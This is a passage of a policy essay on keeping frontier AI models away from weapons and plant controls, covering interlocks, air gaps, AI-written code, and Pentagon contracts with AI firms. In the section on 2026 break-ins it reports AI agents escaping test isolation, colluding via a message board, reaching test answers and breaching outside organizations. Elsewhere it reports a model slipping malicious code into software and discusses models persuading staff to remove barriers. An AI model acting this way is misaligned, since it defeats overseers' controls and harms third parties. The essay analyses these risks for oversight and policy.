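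The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is the standard example of what can happen without an interlock. Its maker left out hardware interlocks that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had and relied on software instead. In an investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner describe six accidents between 1985 and 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. At least three of the patients died. The Therac-20 contained one of the same software errors, but the error only blew fuses because separate circuits blocked the beam.

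An interlock can check only conditions that engineers can build a device to detect, such as the position of a key, a pressure or a speed. It can't distinguish a rocket truck from an ambulance. The interlock has no further effect once the crew turns the key, so a crew that leaves the key turned all night has no protection from it until morning. Locks on nuclear weapons and safety systems in chemical plants use the same principle.

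### Keeping the model off the weapon

An army can also run the model only in a data center, an approach OpenAI has used in its terms with the Pentagon. A drone that loses its radio signal then also loses access to the model, so it can't get a new target from it.

Distance alone doesn't separate an AI model from a weapon. A signal needs about 25 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometers through optical fiber, so a model on another continent can send a drone orders almost as quickly as one in the next building. American crews in Nevada have flown armed drones over Afghanistan. A rule that confines the model to the cloud separates it from the weapon only if somebody also forbids connecting the data center to the weapon.

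Another option is to use the frontier model for analysis and put only narrow software in the weapon. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the US government, defends a related idea. The former officer argues that general models might organize the work, but that it should be done by expert programs or, better, by functions that "only do what you ask" and that the military has tested for that purpose. The argument is about quality, since the kind of error that is a nuisance in an office, such as an invented legal citation, can kill people in a war.

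Narrow software limits what the weapon can do by itself, and testers can measure its error rate on its one task. But a general model that organizes the work decides which function to run and when. Suppose the army has tested a function that finds trucks, another that plots a flight path and another that releases a missile. Even if each works perfectly, the general model can run all three in a row. This arrangement separates the model from the weapon only if the model can't call the functions that act. Under NCSC's civilian version of this rule, analytics, monitoring and business systems should have no direct control over plant equipment.

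### Classified networks

Armed forces may describe a classified network as air-gapped because it has no connection to the public internet. They disconnect it to protect secrets and keep out intruders. A frontier model on such a network has no contact with the internet or the company that made it, so it couldn't easily attack a website, and a foreign hacker would find it hard to reach. But the same network may hold drone footage, target lists and the software that sends orders to weapons. In that case, the air gap separates the model from the outside world but not from the weapons.

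The company also can no longer see how the model is used. When it runs a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw a faulty version. On a classified network, it may depend on the customer to report a problem. Outside researchers have even less information. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine a week of its agents' activity, and they published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A similar analysis of a secret operation would probably not be published.

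The military itself can monitor the model, and it knows more about the mission than any company does, but it is less certain that it will do the monitoring. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten military AI projects, three officials didn't know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment, KJZZ reports. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample was small, though, and some projects were at an early stage.

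### Three paths to one truck

Suppose the army hunting the rocket truck on the forest road installs a frontier model in its classified cloud, the data centers that serve its secret network. The model reads drone reports and radio intercepts, concludes that the truck is hidden behind a sawmill, and recommends a strike at 14:10. Its output can lead to a strike on the truck through people, other software, or code the model wrote earlier.

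The path through people is the simplest. An analyst reads the model's recommendation and takes it to a commander, who orders a strike, and a drone crew carries it out. Any of these people can stop the strike. No technical barrier blocks this path, because the army installed the model to give advice.

A faster path is through battle-management software, which officers use to track forces, match targets with weapons and send orders. If the model can only read from this software, a person still has to enter the target. If an administrator gives the model permission to write, it can enter the truck as a target itself. Depending on its settings, the software may then show the entry to an officer for approval, or it may assign a drone and send the coordinates automatically. Adding one permission and changing one setting can therefore turn the model's advice into a command without any change to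 the drone.

Write access can be dangerous even when it covers nothing that looks like a weapon. For example, the army might let the model update a shared map but reserve targeting for officers. If another program automatically picks targets from the map, the model orders a strike whenever it adds a hostile symbol. To find such a path, engineers have to trace the data through every program that reads it, including programs that another office owns and may later change.

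A model can also affect a strike through code it wrote months earlier. An engineer asks it to repair a routine that converts map coordinates, checks that the routine seems to work and includes it in the next update for the drones. The army may have switched the model off by the time the drones fly, but its code is still running in them. An error in that code could send the missile to a farm next to the sawmill. An air gap around the drones doesn't keep the code out, because technicians deliberately carry the update across it.

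Models can write code much faster than people can check it. In *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI*, Lavelle (2025) describes using two commercial models to make a flight-planning tool for the crews of a Navy patrol aircraft. About three and a half hours after the request, he sent back a working program of more than 5,000 lines, none of them written by a human. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 17 hours to read it once, more than four times as long as it took to make. The program only helped to plan flights, but the same gap between writing and review time applies to code for a weapon. Reviewers may also need to look for malicious code as well as mistakes, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes slipped such code into other people's software in the AI Security Institute's simulations.

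The table compares the barriers on the assumption that the battle-management software is on the same network as the weapons.

| Barrier | Advice to an analyst | Link to battle-management software | Code in the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap between the model and the weapons network | Open | Blocked | Open if staff carry updates across |
| One-way gateway out of the weapons network | Open | Blocked | Open if updates arrive another way |
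| Hardware interlock in the firing circuit | Open | No shot until a person acts | No shot until a person acts, but the shot may miss its target |
| Model runs only in a data center | Open | Open | Open |
| Only narrow software in the weapon | Open | Open | Open if the model wrote that software |
| Classified network that holds the model and the weapons software | Open | Open | Open |

### The Pentagon's rule on AI-written code

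In September 2026 the Pentagon set rules for the path through code. Its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026) requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality". Developers must treat all AI-generated code as unverified, give it the same or similar security tests as handwritten code, and look for subtle bugs and safety problems before they add it to a program. They must also record which models and versions they used, which could help an investigator trace a faulty routine to its source. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that staff could be held responsible if things go wrong, because developers remain fully accountable for code they generate with AI.

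The rule requires authorization on a path that an air gap leaves open. It applies based on a system's function and sets no capability threshold, so it treats a small code-completion program the same as a frontier model.

How much it protects depends on what counts as "safety-critical", which the instruction doesn't define. MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, defines the term by how severe an accident could be, but the instruction doesn't cite it. Code that steers or fires a missile would surely qualify, but a routine that ranks targets on a headquarters computer might not. The instruction also doesn't cover software that the Pentagon funds as research or prototypes until that software moves into acquisition or operational use, and it lets offices request exceptions. It doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the developer.

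In the same instruction, the department also presses for speed, telling teams to automate as much as they can and to remove friction from software delivery. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon wants to buy AI coding tools that handle multi-part engineering tasks with little human intervention. Code.mil's *Play: AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for Pentagon software teams, warns that teams that speed up AI adoption without improving oversight "get more output and more risk". If reviewers receive ten times as much code and no extra time, they may still sign every approval while checking much less.

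### Stuxnet crossed an air gap

Researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010. Its main target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control network had no connection to the internet. People carried the worm in, probably without knowing it, on removable drives or contractors' equipment. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges. Most accounts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, although neither government has admitted it.

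The air gap protected Natanz only if nobody carried in anything harmful, and that happened during routine maintenance. The operators also trusted screens that took their data from the system the worm had altered. A one-way gateway wouldn't have kept the worm out, because the worm didn't arrive over the network. A limit on rotor speed, built into separate hardware, might have prevented some of the damage.

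Still, the air gap made the attack much harder. The attackers couldn't steer the worm remotely, so they had to learn about the plant beforehand and write each step into the code. That probably took a skilled team years. A frontier model might shorten the work. If plant engineers already use the model to write their software, its code can cross the air gap with their approval.

### The break-ins of 2026

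The barriers that failed in 2026 were weaker than an air gap. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in its internal cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The models were running with reduced safeguards, so a released product might behave differently.

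Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that they had reached the solutions to the test they were taking. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into an account at another service.

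OpenAI's tests relied on software controls, and the agents shared flawed infrastructure. Each agent was cut off from the internet, but all of them could reach a common system that offered a way out. Monitoring also failed, even though the tool raised an alarm on June 27. Staff traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through the network, but Axios reports that the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, as much as a failure of security.

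In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke through flawed controls, whereas Anthropic's tests were set up wrongly from the start. Physical barriers protect better than technical ones against that kind of mistake, because a wrong setting can't create a physical connection where none exists.

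Both companies employ computer security specialists, but both wrongly believed that tests were isolated. Neither incident is evidence that a model can cross a true air gap. Still, an armed force that claims its systems are isolated should be able to list the cables, settings and shared services on which that isolation depends.

### People as a route around the barriers

A model that can persuade people can influence the use of a weapon without being connected to it. Suppose an army has put its drones behind an air gap, fitted the launcher with a key and allowed only narrow software in the missile. An analyst receives a report from the model that a rocket truck behind a sawmill will fire within twenty minutes and that no civilians are nearby. The analyst believes it, the commander gives the order and a crew member turns the key. Every barrier has worked as intended, but if the report was wrong,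 the missile may still kill sawmill workers.

A model's confident summary can mislead an officer just by leaving out a blurred image or putting one option first, even if the model doesn't lie or have aims of its own. Language models can also change minds in conversation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, a much weaker model than those of 2026. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model was arguing for the truth with ordinary people, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily a model could mislead a trained officer, but it does suggest that models can change even firmly held views.

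A model could also persuade someone to remove a barrier. An engineer tired of copying files by hand may agree when the model suggests that a direct connection would save time. The model may be right, but the connection could remain long after the job is finished. An engineer with a deadline also has more reason to agree than the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's experiments, who knew they were supposed to refuse.

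But persuading people is slower than using a direct link. To strike a thousand targets, a model would have to persuade people repeatedly, unless one approval covered every target, and any of those people might report it. The army can also change what its analysts see. One analyst could watch the footage before reading the model's conclusion, while another works without the model. The army could limit the model's reports to fixed fields such as location, time and source, which would leave the model less room to argue. But the analysts would lose some useful explanation, and a false location could still send a missile to the wrong place.

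## Limits that AI companies set on military use

The company that makes a frontier model can also try to keep it away from weapons. Its usage policy can list what customers may not do with the model, and a contract can make that list binding. For example, a contract could forbid letting the model fire weapons without human approval. This term has the same aim as a lock on the firing circuit, but it doesn't physically stop a command, so it works only if the company can discover a breach and respond in a way that matters to the customer.

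Anthropic had little ability to enforce its limits on military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Once Anthropic delivered the model, it couldn't change it, switch it off or read the military's prompts. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the scoring software couldn't block anything. The court calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had connected Claude Gov to a drone, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor or a news report.

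A developer can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. Unlike a contract term, this safeguard is part of the model, so it goes wherever the model is installed, including a classified network. But it works only if the model can recognize what a request is for. If a program prompts the model to identify which of forty vehicles in a picture is a rocket launcher, the model may be unable to tell whether the answer will go to an analyst or to a missile.

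### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million over two years. Its usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to AI models, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

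In a January 9, 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to every supplier by ordering the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the order also implied the department would reconsider its own earlier restraints.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. He called the company's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them, according to an account that the government didn't dispute in court. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company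 supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

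They never reached a deal. By September 10, Michael was telling reporters that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Unreliable models or unelected executives

Anthropic gave the Pentagon a technical reason for its limit on weapons. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be. He said the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. He justified the limit on surveillance differently, arguing that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions, and maintained that his exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV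 Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

The technical reason supports only a temporary limit. If a later Claude made fewer targeting mistakes than soldiers, Anthropic could let it control weapons without contradicting itself. Under the case for separation, fewer mistakes would not be enough, because a model can get better at recognizing trucks without getting better at staying within its orders.

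The Pentagon's main argument was about who has the authority to decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and said such decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to technology executives. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company that can forbid autonomous weapons could also forbid support for a war it dislikes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the practical argument that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on. A commander with models from five companies might have to remember five sets of prohibitions during a battle.

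Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in operations. By his account of a December 2025 meeting, the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Rita Lin, the federal judge in California who heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. A company would be poorly placed to approve such exceptions during operations, because the employee answering the phone would know little about the battlefield and wouldn't have a commander's responsibility for the result.

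A company's refusal to sell does little to constrain the military if it can buy a similar model elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Requiring uses to be "lawful" doesn't set a firm limit on autonomous weapons either, because no American statute bans them and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the Pentagon called Anthropic's limits unnecessary because law or military policy already covered them. If so, accepting the limits would have changed little about what the military could do, but it would have given a private company grounds to dispute what the policy meant.

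The Pentagon's appeal to democracy is a good argument against letting a company set the limits on military use, but a weaker one for letting the department set them alone, since Congress is elected too. A law would bind both the department and every vendor. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on military AI in June.

### The court rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled most of them unlawful on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she found no real basis for thinking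 that Anthropic would do so. She also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor.

On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the second designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges gave less weight to the possible financial harm to one company than to the danger of interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions but held that this statute doesn't require a bad motive. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use the restrictions it builds into Claude to block work the department considered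 authorized under its contract.

The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Lin, by contrast, had said that an update requires Anthropic to train a new model to replace the old one, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use.

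Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

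Also on November 20, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those prohibitions would be much broader than the two limits that Judge Lin found Anthropic had refused to drop. Michael may have been describing other terms, such as those for commercial customers.

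For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling discourages companies from training limits into models they sell to the military, because the majority treated Anthropic's ability to train a model to refuse as part of the risk. Trained refusals are harder for a customer to ignore than written terms, especially if the vendor can't see what the customer does.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The main clauses, which OpenAI included in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused to give this kind of permission without exceptions. OpenAI nevertheless lists three red lines, one of which forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

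OpenAI says it can enforce these red lines better than Anthropic could. It runs its models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as the one inside a drone. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device, so its models can't power them. The company also operates the safety software around its models, including classifiers, which are programs that check a model's use for forbidden activity. It sends engineers with security clearances to work with the government.

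The rule keeps OpenAI's models from choosing targets for a drone that has lost its radio link. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, considers lost communications both the strongest military argument for autonomy and one of the most dangerous conditions for it, since nobody can call the weapon back. OpenAI can also cut off a model that runs on its own service, which Anthropic couldn't do with Claude Gov.

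But OpenAI's conclusion doesn't follow when the radio link works. Suppose a drone over the forest road sends its pictures to a data center. A model there picks out the rocket truck, other software returns the coordinates, and the drone attacks. No person has selected the truck, so the drone and the remote model together fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Even if the model needs ten seconds to answer, the drone can still hit a parked truck.

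The contract covers part of this gap. The wording that OpenAI published forbids the Pentagon from letting the company's system "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where the law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. The red line has no such condition. If a policy required a commander to approve an attack on all rocket trucks in the forest, but not each strike, the contract might allow the model to choose every truck. Lawyers could also argue about whether a model directs a weapon "independently" when an officer approves its choices in batches.

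OpenAI says the contract ties the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when the two sides signed it, even if the government later loosens them. This matters because the Pentagon has orders to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The published wording only partly supports this claim. It cites the directive's January 2023 version in a sentence about testing weapons, but its clause on human control mentions policy without giving a date. The language the company added on March 2 concerns surveillance and intelligence agencies, not weapons.

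Classifiers may not detect a breach either. OpenAI can check what goes into its model and what comes out, but not necessarily what the military's software does with the output. A request for the coordinates of every rocket truck in a picture looks the same whether an officer reads the reply or a launcher receives it. Requests in an identical format every two seconds throughout the night might reveal that the replies are going to a launcher. OpenAI's engineers would be more likely to discover this if the military let them trace the connections between programs. The company describes its staff as "in the loop", but it doesn't claim that they approve strikes.

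A military contractor could also use OpenAI's cloud model to label thousands of pictures, then use the labeled pictures to train a small image program for a drone. The drone would contain no OpenAI model, so the cloud-only rule wouldn't apply, even though the drone's ability to recognize trucks would come partly from one.

In a message to his staff that later appeared in the press, Amodei called the safety measures that OpenAI and the Pentagon had announced "safety theater," according to the District Court. He was criticizing a rival on the day it won a contract his company had lost, and his description is too harsh because OpenAI can at least withdraw its service. But it might hesitate to do so during a battle, when soldiers could depend on it. The first time it did, the Pentagon could complain, as it has about Anthropic, that a vendor had interfered with a military operation.

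### Google, xAI and Meta

A company's public terms are a poor guide to what its military customers may do, because a negotiated contract can replace them. Anthropic's military contract replaced its public terms even before the dispute.

Google has moved furthest from its earlier position. In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone footage, it pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge from its principles in February 2025. Meta prohibited military uses in the terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. According to Canadian Lawyer, the Wall Street Journal reported that xAI, like OpenAI, had accepted the Pentagon's demands.

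These positions differ less in practice than on paper. Under Hegseth's memorandum, new Pentagon contracts with any of these companies should contain the "any lawful use" clause. A contract could still add restrictions, as OpenAI says its own does, so the clause alone isn't enough to tell what each company has agreed to.

How a company distributes its model also affects which limits it can enforce. Someone who downloads Meta's Llama model can run it on a private computer or try to fit a small version into a drone, and Meta has no technical means of stopping this. A developer that runs its model only on its own computers has more control, provided it can recognize a forbidden use.

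### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that the Pentagon had used Claude in the raid. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays a similar report from Al Jazeera. Claude's role remains unclear. It could have been anything from summarizing documents to helping plan the raid.

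More is known about the war with Iran, which began around the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that the military used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven and helps analysts find possible targets. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran after the talks failed. Vincent reports that Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had moved its Maven work off Anthropic's models months earlier, and that Maven users had since tried newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The evidence that Claude was part of Maven is good, but there is much less evidence about what it contributed to particular strikes.

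None of these accounts describes a frontier model launching a weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that Maven presents targets and people decide what to do with them, but it doubts that analysts can properly check so many recommendations at the speed of the Iran campaign. It also mentions targeting errors in that war but doesn't show that Claude caused any of them, and a strike can also go wrong because of old intelligence or a human mistake.

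Using Claude in this way probably didn't break Anthropic's terms, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare but allowed intelligence analysis. After an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in one operation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The court record doesn't name the operation.

Limits like Anthropic's and OpenAI's are therefore function lines, though they bind only the products of a few frontier developers.

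## Critical infrastructure: where AI may touch the controls

The contracts between AI companies and the Pentagon deal mainly with military uses. A utility that buys the same models has to decide for itself how much access to give them to its pumps and breakers. A model's mistake is more serious in a pump's controller, where it can change what comes out of people's taps, than in the billing office, where it produces a wrong bill.

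### The layers of a plant

Engineers often use the Purdue model to divide a plant into levels, with the physical equipment at the bottom and the business offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses these levels to sort the ways a utility might use AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia and five other countries. The table applies the levels to a waterworks that adds chlorine to drinking water.

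| Level | Equipment at the waterworks | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5: business networks | Computers for billing, email and planning | Improving business processes, analyzing plant data |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Database of past readings | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 2: control room | Screens on which operators watch and command the process | Spotting early signs of a fault |
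| 1: local controllers | Small computer that sets the chlorine pump's speed | Detecting abnormal readings, keeping a known safe state |
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensor and pump | Supplying data to train models |

Readings travel up through the levels and commands travel down. According to CISA, utilities typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3. They use large language models, the technology behind most frontier models, at the business levels, sometimes on data the plant has exported.

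Vendors may upset this arrangement because some plant devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A waterworks could therefore connect an outside model to level 1 just by replacing an old controller. CISA suggests asking vendors whether their products can run without continuous internet access, and specifying in the contract when the operator can switch off the AI features.

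### Why the safety system is independent

A waterworks controller reads a chlorine sensor and speeds up or slows down the chlorine pump. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps adding chlorine. To guard against this, engineers can install a second sensor with its own circuit, used only to cut power to the pump when chlorine passes a limit. Industry calls this a safety instrumented system.

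It is much less useful if it tends to fail along with the controller. Suppose the controller fails dangerously *f* = 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond *p* = 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, an overdose happens *f* × *p* = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that in a fraction *c* of cases, whatever broke the controller also disables the safety system. The yearly rate becomes

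*f* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*).

If *c* is 10 percent, the rate is 0.0109, or about once in 92 years. That makes an overdose almost eleven times as likely, even though each system is as reliable as before. This is a common-cause failure, and the cause could be a shared sensor, power supply or piece of software.

A frontier model could also be a shared cause of failure. If it runs the pump and can also change the safety limit, one error about the chlorine level can defeat both the control system and the safety system. The same could happen if engineers use the model to write the software for both systems, even if the model never runs in the plant.

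In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware now called Triton. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it set to allow changes. The plant escaped disaster because the controllers detected a fault and shut it down. The safety equipment was separate from the equipment that ran the plant, but the attackers could reach both over the network.

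### A grid operator short of power

A grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal value, which is 60 hertz in North America. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves and the whole grid can collapse. As a last resort, the operator cuts off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, which is called load shedding.

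Suppose an AI model forecasts on a hot afternoon that a grid will be 1,200 megawatts short at 18:30. The model controls nothing at this point. Operators can check its forecast against another, ask power stations for more electricity and pay factories to use less. A false alarm wastes money, and a missed shortage leaves less time to prepare. But software that only informs people can still contribute to a disaster if they have no other source of information. Before the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, the alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working, and its operators didn't realize this for more than an hour while power lines were failing.

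By 18:00 the shortage is nearly certain, and the model recommends cutting forty feeders, the lines that each supply a neighborhood or a few large customers. The model has largely chosen who loses power. An operator with ten minutes to review the list has 15 seconds for each feeder, too little time to find out that one of them serves a hospital with a broken backup generator. A bad list can also make the shortage worse. In Texas in February 2021, load shedding cut power to gas facilities that supplied fuel to power stations. Simple software can check a list against a register of critical customers, but many of the Texas gas facilities weren't on one.

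If the model sends the commands itself, it saves those ten minutes, which could matter, since the Texas grid came within about five minutes of collapse. But nobody reads the list before the power is cut, and an account that can open forty breakers may also be able to open four hundred. Shedding far too much load is also dangerous because it raises the grid's frequency, which can force generators to disconnect.

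Engineers could put a simple controller between the model and the breakers. It would accept commands only for listed feeders and refuse to cut more than 1,200 megawatts in total. By setting those limits, the operator authorizes cuts within them in advance. The model could still cut 1,200 megawatts on an evening with no shortage. The controller could also block cuts until it measured a low frequency, but then the model couldn't act before the frequency fell, and acting early is one reason to use a model.

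### Relays already cut power without asking

Grids also shed load automatically. A relay may follow a rule such as "if the frequency stays below 59.3 hertz for a tenth of a second, open this breaker." Like other protective relays, it acts within a fraction of a second without anyone's approval.

A technician can test this rule by feeding the relay one false signal just above the threshold and another just below it. The relay has few inputs and can open only the breakers wired to it. A frontier model accepts almost any text or image, so no test can cover everything it might receive. CISA notes that developers usually build in some randomness, so a language model may respond differently to the same input.

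Fixed rules can also do harm. During the 2003 blackout, some relays, working as designed, treated overloaded lines as short-circuited and disconnected them, which helped the blackout spread. A system that could assess the whole grid might have kept those lines in service, which is a real argument for more intelligent protection systems. Still, investigators could establish exactly which rule had caused each disconnection, and the industry later changed how utilities set such relays. If a frontier model had disconnected the lines, investigators might not have been able to find the cause or be sure that it had been fixed.

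Many modern relays are networked computers, so a utility that relies on them to contain a model's mistakes has to make sure the model can't change their settings.

### What CISA and its partners recommend

CISA's guidance is the most specific official advice on AI in plants, but it is voluntary. It comes close to recommending separation for safety functions, advising that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". CISA's reason is that these models are unreliable and, among other problems, tend to invent plausible but false answers. The guidance doesn't discuss a model that deliberately exceeds its instructions.

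For other control tasks, CISA recommends a form of human authorization. It advises utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA still expects some AI to update control logic, the program a controller follows, and suggests adding points where a person can intervene. It also prefers designs, such as one-way gateways, that send data out of the plant without giving the AI persistent inbound access.

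Operators also need to know how often the AI is wrong. CISA advises them to compare false alarms with the base rate, which is how often the real problem occurs. Suppose one generator in 200 is about to fail in a given month, and a model catches 90 percent of these but raises an alarm for 5 percent of healthy ones. Among 20,000 generators, it flags 90 of the 100 that are failing and 995 of the 19,900 that are healthy, so only about 8 percent of its alarms are correct. An engineer can use such alarms to decide what to inspect, but a program that shut down every flagged generator would itself cause a shortage.

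CISA also wants utilities to set thresholds for returning to ordinary automation or manual operation when the AI performs badly. This works only if staff can still run the plant by hand, and CISA warns that they may lose that skill if they rely heavily on AI.

The US Department of Energy has put more emphasis on testing. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes Mjölnir, a platform where utilities and grid operators can upload a model and attack it to see how easily someone could manipulate it or extract data from it. The platform can help a utility choose between models, but it doesn't separate them from equipment or require anyone to approve their actions.

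### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for these systems until December 2, 2027.

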